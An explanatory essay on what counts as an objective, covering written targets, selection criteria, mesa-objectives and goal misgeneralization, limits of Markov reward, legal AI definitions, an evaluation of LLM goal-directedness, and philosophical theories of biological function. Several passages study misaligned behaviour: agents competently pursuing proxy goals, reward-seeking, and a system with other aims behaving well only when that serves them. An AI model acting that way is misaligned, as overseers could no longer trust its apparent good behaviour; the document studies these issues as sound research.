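# What counts as an objective: written targets, selection criteria and the goals a system pursues

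## Three things called an objective

An objective is what a system or process aims at. Engineers, biologists, psychologists, economists and machine learning researchers all use the word for very different things. A thermostat's objective is to keep a room at 20 degrees, a gene's is to get copied, a chess-playing neural network's is to win, and a student's is to finish a degree. It isn't obvious that these statements describe the same kind of fact. Somebody set the thermostat's target, but nobody set one for the gene, which exists today because earlier copies of it spread. The student has a plan in mind, and people disagree about whether the network has anything comparable.

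People use "objective" for three different things, which causes some of the confusion. A *written target* is an objective that someone has stated explicitly, such as the number on a dial, a scoring rule in a program or an instruction to an employee. A *selection criterion* is the measure by which a process such as evolution or training keeps some candidates and discards others. A *goal* is what a system itself pursues, regardless of what anyone built it for or what process produced it. A written target needs an author, whereas a selection criterion needs variants and something that sorts them but can exist without an author, as in natural selection. In machine learning, the formula that the designer wrote is usually also the selection criterion, which is one reason people confuse the two.

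### The maze with red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary agent that learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. The agent gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, and the example works only if nothing else in them is. Once the agent does well, it is placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

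The designer presumably wanted an agent that finds doors, whatever their colour. Training scored the reaching of doors, in the mazes that it used. What the agent itself pursues is harder to say, because several answers fit everything it has done so far:

| What the agent might be pursuing | In the training mazes | In the new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a door | Goes to the red door | Goes to the blue door |
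| Reaching something red | Goes to the red door | Goes to a red object |
| Reaching a red door | Goes to the red door | Finds nothing that fits, so its behaviour is anyone's guess |
| Nothing, it only has habits that happen to end at red doors | Goes to the red door | Possibly wanders or gets stuck |

Hubinger and colleagues discuss doors and red things as possible goals, and add in a footnote that the agent might not generalise at all. The red-door row is an addition to theirs, and more rows could be added. Nothing in the training record favours one over another. The record supports at most an *apparent goal*, the objective an observer would infer from behaviour alone, and here different observers could reasonably infer different ones.

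In this version the written target and the selection criterion have the same content, but a small change makes all three objectives differ. Suppose the designer writes in the project plan that the agent should get out of the maze, but programs the reward for touching a door, because in every training maze the door leads outside, and the agent comes to pursue red things. In a maze with a blue exit, a blue cupboard door and a red cushion, the written target is the exit, the selection criterion scores the exit and the cupboard door equally, and the agent goes to the cushion.

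*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar division, using the example of a robot that has to carry a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug in good time without breaking anything. The designer might write down a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The third part is what the robot does when it is switched on. This describes the robot's behaviour, and saying that the robot has a goal is a further claim about what that behaviour is for.

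### Criteria, policies, rewards and utilities

What a written target, a selection criterion and a goal have in common is an *outcome criterion*: a rule that says which results count as success, or that ranks results from better to worse. "The agent reaches a door" is one such rule and "the agent reaches something red" is another. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a paper on tasks that people and AI systems carry out together, uses the word "target" in nearly this sense, for whatever determines what counts as a successful outcome, regardless of the form it takes. An outcome criterion does nothing by itself. It becomes a written target when someone states it, a selection criterion when a process sorts candidates by it, and a goal when a system pursues it. One criterion can play all three roles in the same system, which is what designers usually hope for. (What it takes for a system to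 pursue something is the contested part.)

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The maze agent's policy gives the probability of going up, down, left or right for each possible view of a maze. A complete policy covers mazes that the agent has never been in, so the designer never sees all of it. The training mazes show only one part, where the rows of the table above match.

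A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to states or actions, and people use it to train or evaluate a policy. Here it is the rule "1 at a door, 0 elsewhere". In reinforcement learning, the selection criterion is generally the expected return, which is the total reward that a policy collects on average, in this case over the training mazes. The criterion therefore depends on both the reward function and the choice of mazes, and a designer who adds a few blue doors to the training set changes the criterion without changing the reward function. Other branches of machine learning use a *loss function*, which works the same way except that training pushes the number down instead of up.

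A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It only summarises preferences, while a reward function supplies feedback during training, but the two are easy to confuse because they can look identical on paper. If the maze agent prefers the red cushion to the blue exit, any utility function that describes its preferences gives the cushion the higher number, even though the reward function gives the cushion 0.

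### Selection by results

The reward function and the agent's preferences can differ like this because training acts on what the agent does. Hubinger and colleagues put the point in two lines. They call the selection criterion the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. For the goal of a trained system that searches for good actions they use the term mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the agent and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that results from them. Then, if the agent is perfectly good at pursuing its own objective,

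$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

The left expression describes training, which picks the $\theta$ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The right expression describes the agent, which picks the policy that does best by its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear on the left and affects the score only through the policy, so any two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour in the training mazes get the same score.

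Varying the colour of the doors in the training data would help with the ambiguity about colour. But Hubinger and colleagues give a second example in which the data are good enough and the ambiguity remains. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that pursues button presses and an agent that pursues lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but selection by behaviour doesn't use this information, because the two agents behave identically.

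### Optimized for, and optimizing for

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish what a system is *optimized for*, which they call its purpose, from what it *optimizes for*, which they call its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. People looked through possible shapes and materials for something that would keep water in a bottle and settled on the cap, so it is fair to say that the cap is optimized for holding water in. The cap is just a rigid object, so it doesn't optimize for anything itself.

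The example comes from Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against a natural-sounding definition, on which a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so under this definition the cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. Filan admits that this case isn't conclusive, because a rival definition already excludes anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. The post therefore adds a harder case, Filan's liver, which is complicated and without which Filan would be dead and earning nothing. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make Filan much richer. Still, it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing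 Filan's bank balance.

Every trained system is optimized for something, almost by definition, since *Subjective functions* (2025) distinguishes learning from other kinds of change by improvement on an objective function. But a trained system may not itself optimize for anything. A network that labels images is optimized for a low error rate, but Hubinger and colleagues see no general reason to think that it performs any optimization when it labels a picture. The maze agent in the last row of the table, which has only habits, would be in the same position as the cap. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search internally through options, but some people require less than that to say a system has a goal.

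### When circumstances change

A designer can ignore this as long as the mazes stay the same. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things are then equally useful, and calling either of them "an agent with the objective of reaching doors" does no harm. Problems start with *distribution shift*, a change between the situations in which a process selected a system and those in which the system now acts. The shift is obvious when a robot leaves the laboratory and meets people who get in its way, or objects that its gripper can't hold. Hubinger and colleagues also count slighter changes, such as a system running for longer than it did in training or building up more memories.

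*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term *proxy goal* for a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. Redness is a proxy for doors in this sense. An agent that has picked up a proxy fails by competently advancing the wrong goal, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes from acting incompetently in new situations. The maze agent that bumps around among the blue doors is incompetent, and better navigation would fix the problem. The agent that goes straight to the red cushion already navigates well, so improving its navigation would only get it there sooner. Researchers have trained real agents in mazes much like this one, in work from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch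 and colleagues, 2021) to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), and some of these agents do competently pursue the wrong object.

Living things show a similar gap. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the day. Wright held that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial light can show this. He took its function, the effect that explains why the behaviour is there, to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. But he accepts the main point, that what a behaviour tracks and what it evolved for can be two things that merely go together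 in nature. Artificial light can separate them.

### Five accounts

None of this settles what has to be the case for a statement such as "the agent's objective is to reach red things" to be true. There are five main accounts:

- A system's objective is the target that someone has written down for it.
- A system's objective is the result for which some process selected it, the one that explains why it exists or has the form it has.
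- A system has a goal when its behaviour keeps arriving at the same result from different starting points and in spite of disturbances.
- A system has a goal when an observer can explain or predict its behaviour better by supposing that it has one than by describing it in some other way.
- A system has a goal when some state inside it represents a result and the system uses that state to choose what it does.

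## Objectives as targets that someone writes down

On the simplest of the five accounts, a system has an objective once somebody has stated what would count as success for it. A thermostat's objective is 20 degrees because someone turned the dial to 20. The objective is still 20 degrees if the boiler breaks down and the room cools to 12, and it becomes 18 as soon as someone turns the dial to 18, before anything in the room has changed. One can find the objective by reading the dial, the specification or the code, without watching the system or opening it up.

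Engineers mostly use "objective" to mean a target that someone has written down. If two people disagree about whether a delivery robot works, they can compare what it does with the requirements in the order. A drawback of this definition is that genes and plankton have no objectives.

### Conditions and scores

Written targets come in several forms. An *achievement goal* is a condition to bring about, such as being outside a maze, and it is complete once the condition holds. A *maintenance goal* is a condition to preserve, such as a room at 20 degrees, so a system can fail at it but never complete it. Avoiding something is also a maintenance goal, since it means preserving the opposite condition. A *score* to be maximised ranks results without dividing them into successes and failures, and a higher score is always better unless someone adds a cut-off.

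The form of an objective matters because a bare condition leaves out distinctions such as which failures are worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a textbook grid with one goal square and one square on fire. If the objective is only "reach the goal", an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves the starting square fail equally. Scoring the goal as 1 and the fire as −1 distinguishes them.

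Most written targets apply to results, but some apply to the actions themselves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the first kind consequentialist and the second deontological. Its example of a deontological target is training a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist targets are appealing because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

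### What uses the target, and when

A classical planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions in advance. Suppose three blocks, a, b and c, are on a table, and the goal condition is that a sits on b and b sits on c. The planner has a list of actions that specifies when each is possible and what it changes. It works out which arrangements the available actions would lead to, then which could follow those, and checks each against the goal condition. When one fits, the planner outputs the actions that lead to it. If someone changes the condition to "c sits on a", the same planner produces a different plan.

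A loss function, by contrast, affects a network only during training. When engineers train a network to label images, the loss function compares the network's answer with the correct label and gives a number for how wrong it was. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the loss, then changes them all slightly to lower it. After many repetitions, training stops, and the finished network uses those numbers to compute labels without the loss function. Someone could delete the loss function, or rewrite it to favour wrong labels, and the network would still label images exactly as before.

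A reward function can be used while a system is acting or only while it is being trained. A chess program may look several moves ahead, score the positions, and use the scores to choose its move. The maze agent has no access to its reward function when it acts, because only the training algorithm used it.

A prompt is the text that a person gives to a language model. The model takes it as input whenever it produces more text, so changing the prompt changes the behaviour at once, as with the planner. But a programmer wrote the step in which the planner compares arrangements with its goal, and nobody wrote such a step for the language model. The effect of "build the tallest tower you can" depends on how training has shaped the model's responses to sentences like that one.

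| Written target | What uses it | When | Effect of rewriting it once the system is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | The planner | While it chooses a plan | A different plan |
| Loss function | The training algorithm | During training | None, unless someone trains the network again |
| Prompt | The language model | While it produces text | Usually different behaviour, though not necessarily what the prompt asks for |

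### What a reward function can express

A designer who uses reinforcement learning has to express the target as a reward function. The function can easily give 1 for reaching a condition, or −1 for every minute that a room is too cold, but it isn't obvious that every target can be expressed this way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

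Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because either the world or the agent may be unpredictable, the preferences also cover gambles, which are probability distributions over histories. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest observation and action.

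Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
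- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these four conditions exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function $u$. We can already define a reward from $u$ by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history so far. But calculating this reward generally requires remembering the whole history, so the reward isn't Markov.

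The fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Let $t$ be a single step, one observation and one action, and let $t \cdot A$ be the gamble $A$ with that step placed in front. In terms of utility, the condition is that each step has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

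Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step. Rearranging gives $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)u(B)$. The quantity on each side is therefore the same whatever comes after $t$, and we can call it $r(t)$. For any history $h$ it follows that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which makes utility a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if all five conditions hold. The result also covers the case where the preferences belong to a designer and not to the agent, which is the relevant case for written targets.

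Some sensible-sounding goals fail the conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants to carry as many passengers as possible, provided that its average energy use stays at or below 10 units a day. A cautious schedule carries 20 passengers on 8 units, and a fast one carries 30 on 14, so the firm has to prefer the cautious one. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxi in the garage half the time. The averages fall to 4 and 7 units, so both schedules are within the limit and the firm should prefer the fast one. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, and a second example about risk, in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If its goal puts enough weight on a steady total, it should choose whichever number it didn't get the first time. A Markov reward can't express this unless the reward can depend on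 the first number.

Abel and colleagues reach a similar limit more directly. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward function makes those policies optimal and all others worse. Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. For example, a robot might bring coffee or tea to a morning meeting and then to an afternoon meeting, with instructions to bring a different drink to each, in either order.

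The reward can depend on the meeting and the drink. Let $m_c$ and $m_t$ be what coffee and tea contribute to the total return in the morning, and let $a_c$ and $a_t$ be what they contribute in the afternoon. The return $V$ of any policy is one morning term plus one afternoon term, so

$$V(\text{coffee, tea}) + V(\text{tea, coffee}) = m_c + a_t + m_t + a_c = V(\text{coffee, coffee}) + V(\text{tea, tea}).$$

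If the two acceptable policies were the only optimal ones, both terms on the left would equal the highest possible return and both terms on the right would be lower, so the two sides couldn't be equal. Therefore, no such reward function exists.

This proof relies on the afternoon meeting coming next whatever the robot does in the morning. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general argument that also covers cases where actions affect which state comes next. All optimal policies under a given reward share the same values for each action in each state. A reward function therefore determines a list of optimal actions for each state, and any policy that chooses only from these lists is optimal. If coffee and tea are both on the list at both meetings, bringing coffee twice is optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make "always go in the same direction" the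 task, or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

If the afternoon state includes a record of the morning's drink, the designer can give a reward of 1 for bringing the other drink. Sometimes it is enough for the acceptable policies to rank above the others. "Bring coffee at least once" has three acceptable policies, and no reward makes exactly those three optimal, but a reward that favours coffee at both meetings puts all three above bringing tea twice. The designer can also use a reward made of several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that such rewards can pick out every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases, though Bowling and colleagues point out that this added expressiveness means giving up at least one of their conditions.

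Abel and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises only in contrived examples. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Matching rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs an exact description of the environment. A task may also have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

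These results don't refute the first account, because "bring different drinks" is a clear target in English. Abel and colleagues separate the definition of a task from the means of conveying it to a learner, and the limits apply to the means. But a designer who can't express the task in the reward will have to train on something else, which leaves two written targets that conflict.

### "Explicit or implicit objectives" in law

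Legal definitions of AI have had to cover systems for which nobody stated an objective. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase. Recital 12 explains only that AI systems can operate according to explicitly defined or implicit objectives, and that these may differ from the system's intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. The changes to Article 3 start at point 14, as shown in the text of the amendments in *AI Act Documents*.

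The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly into the system, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward to optimise. They describe implicit objectives as unstated goals that may be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

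The guidelines distinguish both kinds of objective from the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department with its work. The guidelines call the objectives internal to the system and the purpose external. "Internal" here refers to the tasks the system performs and their results, not to what is represented inside it.

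An explicit objective in this sense is a written target. This description fits a planner better than a trained network, because developers encode a goal condition into the planner itself but encode a network's cost function into the training program, and the finished network runs without it. A prompt fits neither case well, because the user states it and the developer never encoded it.

Implicit objectives don't belong to the first account. An objective deduced from behaviour is an apparent goal, and several may fit the behaviour equally well, as with the red doors. The guidelines' paragraphs on objectives offer no rule for choosing between them. The lack of a rule may not matter much for the law, which presumably mentions implicit objectives so that a developer can't avoid regulation by never writing one down. But without one, the legal definition doesn't help identify which objective a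 particular system has.

### Whether the system pursues the target

Taken literally, the first account gives a brick an objective if someone writes "get to the top of the hill" on it. A defender might reply that the target has to play some part in how the system came about or how it works. If playing a part in its making is enough, the image-labelling network qualifies, and so does the maze agent that heads for the red cushion, because a stated reward shaped both. But this gives them at most a purpose conferred by selection. If instead the system has to use the target in choosing what to do, the planner still qualifies, but the brick and the network don't. But then it no longer matters whether anyone wrote the target down, because a planner would pursue its goal condition just as well if a memory fault had put the condition there.

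Theoretical work often assumes that this gap does not exist. Marklund and colleagues model a designer whose real preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent gets a proxy instead. For example, a firm that wants reliable software from a coding agent might write down the number of tests passed. They measure how much information the proxy contains about the real preferences, and show that any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy must be at least that long. Under further conditions, they prove that a highly capable agent with a fixed proxy for outcomes will do worse than a policy that knows nothing about the world, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. The agent in their model always picks the policy that maximises the proxy, as a perfect planner would. The proof does not show that a trained network does the same.

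For prompts, there is a direct attempt to measure the gap. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that could do it but doesn't make full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

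where $R_\pi$ is the return that the model's policy earns, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same level of relevant ability as the model. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and that it actually builds one of 16 cm. Its score is then 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

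The tasks took place in a text-based blocks world. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure it any number of times, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would help. In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In the second, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The third also required building the towers, while 20 per cent of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared in the reports. The last task combined all of these. To estimate what a model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of each task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it made only the errors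 it had made on the parts.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers. The longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the two-block task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities.

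These models are old now, so their scores don't show how well current ones would do. The distinction between a stated goal and the effort that goes into it still applies. Every model in a given task had the same written target, so the first account can't capture the differences between them.

We can't tell from a low score what a model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that training may also have favoured short outputs and quick completion, which conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that measures each block once could be putting little effort into building the tallest tower, or full effort into building a decent tower in few steps. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think Everitt and colleagues' method could help separate ability from direction.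 They also raise the problem, which applies here, of telling a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain time.

High scores are ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well when good behaviour serves those aims. A model prompted to build the tallest tower could do so because the prompt asks for it, or because it expects the scoring process to reward tall towers, which would be reward-seeking.

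## Objectives as what a thing was selected for

The heart is for pumping blood, though nobody wrote that down as a target. It also makes a thumping sound that is useful to doctors, but it isn't for making that sound. The second account uses history to distinguish the two effects, and defines a thing's objective as the effect that explains why the thing exists or has the form it has. Philosophers call this an *etiological* account (etiology is the study of causes), and they call the objective a *function*.

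### Wright's two conditions

The philosopher Larry Wright published the best-known version in 1973. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. Blood circulation is a consequence of having a heart, and it is also why animals have hearts. The thumping is a consequence too, but it isn't why animals have hearts.

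The analysis also works for manufactured parts. If a designer puts a screw into a machine to connect two other parts, the screw is there because it connects them. Suppose instead that the designer forgot about the connection, and a loose screw happened to fall into exactly the right place. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, discusses this case, which comes from Philip Kitcher. Kitcher thought the fallen screw has the function of connecting the parts. Wright's conditions imply that it doesn't, since the screw got there by luck. If a mechanic later finds the screw and leaves it in because the machine needs it, it presumably has the function from then on.

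Definitions before Wright's were much longer. Godfrey-Smith attributes their length to the assumption, held by Carl Hempel among others, that explaining something means being able to infer it. Nobody can infer that hearts exist from the fact that blood needs to circulate. Wright required only that an explanation rule out some of the alternatives, and citing an effect of the heart can do that.

But the two conditions are too broad. Godfrey-Smith adapts a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The small rock would wash away if it weren't holding up the larger one. So it is there because it holds up the larger rock, which meets both conditions, but it would be strange to say that this is what the small rock is for.

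### Copies, selection and learning

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, avoids the problem by requiring a particular kind of history, which the rock in the stream lacks. Roughly, an item can have F as its *proper function* in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist partly because they did. Your heart has the function of pumping blood in this way, because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood and this helped spread the genes for hearts. Alternatively, the item may be produced by something else that has the function of doing F and normally does F by producing such items. A can opener that works on a completely new principle has no ancestors, but it can get its function from its designer's intentions, because Millikan thinks intentions have functions too.

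Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends the similar view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. One objection to both views is that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that the definition is like "water is H₂O", which describes what water is rather than what people have in mind when they use the word. Neander does want to analyse a concept, but it is the one present-day biologists use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains.

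A trait's function can change even if the trait changes little. The encyclopedia gives the example of feathers, which may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. To handle such cases, Godfrey-Smith counts as functions only the effects that have recently kept a trait in the population.

Selection also happens within a single life. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and cry that way from then on. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that such processes create new functions even when nothing gets copied. On this view, an activity is a thing's function if it caused that thing to last when its rivals did not.

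Garson's main example is a kitten with one eye covered from birth. Over the next few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, because the connections from that eye displace the others. Disuse alone doesn't explain the change, since it doesn't happen in a kitten with both eyes covered. The connections that remain get the function of doing whatever let them displace the others, which is carrying visual information. Connections between neurons don't have offspring, but what they did still explains why they are there.

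This extension means that a single system can have conflicting functions. Garson's example in *Functions and Populations* (2024) is the brain's reward system, which may have the evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex but acquire, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. Garson sees this as an interesting consequence, not a fault. It seems right for an account of objectives, because evolution and learning select by different criteria, which need not always agree.

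A new problem for this theory is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and we don't want to say that their hardness has a function. Garson originally replied that selection requires a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting, and that rocks scattered on a beach don't affect each other this way. Critics responded with the example of rocks that tumble down a mountain and smash each other up on the way. Garson now accepts that the theory needs a substantial revision to exclude them.

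### Accidents and defects

People put up with these difficulties because the account explains two things that are hard to explain on rival accounts. One is the difference between a function and a lucky benefit. Godfrey-Smith illustrates it with fruit flies that the biologist Richard Levins studied. Heat makes the flies develop faster and end up smaller. Larger flies retain moisture better, so being large helps in dry places. In a Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cooler ones are dry, so the flies grow large where size helps them. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the flies end up small where being small is worst for them.

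The Middle Eastern flies benefit from how their bodies respond to heat, but they would respond this way even without the benefit, because the response follows from the fly's basic chemistry. Godfrey-Smith therefore denies that the response has the function of adjusting the fly's size to dry conditions. An account based only on present benefits would have trouble ruling that function out.

A thing can malfunction without losing its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener, though a bad one. On the etiological account, a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, while its ability to pump depends on its present condition, so a heart can have the function without the ability.

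Robert Cummins's rival account defines a part's function as its contribution to some ability of a larger system. Millikan objects that clouds would then have the function of making rain, because they contribute to the water cycle, even though clouds have no purpose and can't be defective. A heart that can't pump would also have no function to fail at, because it contributes nothing. Godfrey-Smith thinks Cummins's account can handle the bad heart by comparing it with other hearts, which do pump. That works when most members of a kind succeed, but Millikan had already pointed out that mating displays would still be mating displays even if most of them failed to attract a mate.

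Godfrey-Smith concludes that biologists use both notions, one to explain why a part is there and the other to explain how a system works. Only the first is a possible account of what a part is *for*.

### Plankton, frogs and goals

So far this is an account of functions, which may or may not tell us what anything pursues. Okasha, discussing the biologist Ernst Mayr, who ties goals to evolved programs, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers don't do anything that could be directed at a goal. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two often seem to be the same. If a bird dances to attract mates, for example, it makes little difference whether we call this the dance's function or its goal.

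Wright's plankton, which move up and down to keep the light around them constant, are the standard case in which the goal a system pursues differs from what it was selected for. If Okasha is right that the benefit of this behavior is safety from predators and not oxygen, an experimenter with a lamp could lead the plankton to a more dangerous depth while they still kept the light constant.

Wright thought that a function could differ from a goal in two ways: by merely accompanying it, or by resulting from it. Okasha accepts only the first. Suppose a behaviour $b$ leads to a goal $g$, which leads to a further consequence $c$ that helps the animal survive:

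$$b \rightarrow g \rightarrow c.$$

If $c$ helped the animal's ancestors, then so did $g$, because $g$ is how they got $c$. So we could call either $g$ or $c$ the function. Choosing one effect as "the" function is partly a convention about how to divide a chain of causes. To separate function from goal clearly, we need two effects that occurred together in the past without one causing the other.

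The same problem comes up with the frog, a common example in this literature. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it, and in its natural surroundings most such things are flies. When it snaps at a dark speck, it usually swallows a fly, so it is better fed and has more offspring. Every step helped to spread the habit of snapping, so it isn't clear whether the habit is for catching specks, catching flies or getting fed.

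*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a related complaint by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, using an example in which all flies are small, dark, flying things and nothing else is. Catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things then seem to be the same biological function, because every frog that did one did the other.

A defender of the account can answer part of this. Catching flies helped frogs because flies were nourishing, and a frog that caught equally dark but inedible specks would have gained nothing. So snapping was selected because it brought in food, and darkness was only a sign of food. This seems right to me as an account of what snapping is for, but it widens the gap between function and goal. When a frog catches a small pellet that someone has rolled past it, the snapping has failed at its function, although on any ordinary description the frog has done what it set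 out to do. The same is true of the maze agent that goes to the red cushion.

### Behaviour for the sake of something

In Wright's separate analysis of goals, which Millikan quotes, an animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. For instance, a cat crouches for the sake of catching a bird if crouching tends to lead to catching birds and the cat crouches because of this.

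Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, makes several criticisms of this. Wright thought that the consequences of a human action explain it, and that we extend this way of talking to animals as a metaphor, leaving out the reference to purpose. Nissen denies that consequences explain human action. Someone who walks to a shop for milk does so because she wants milk and believes that the shop sells it. She would still go if, unknown to her, the shop had closed down the day before and walking there had no tendency to get her milk. If the consequences don't explain her action, we have no such explanation to extend to the cat. Nissen also thinks there is evidence that people keep the reference to purpose when they extend the metaphor.

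Another criticism is that Wright's analysis risks implying backward causation. The cat catches the bird after crouching, so the catch can't cause the crouching.

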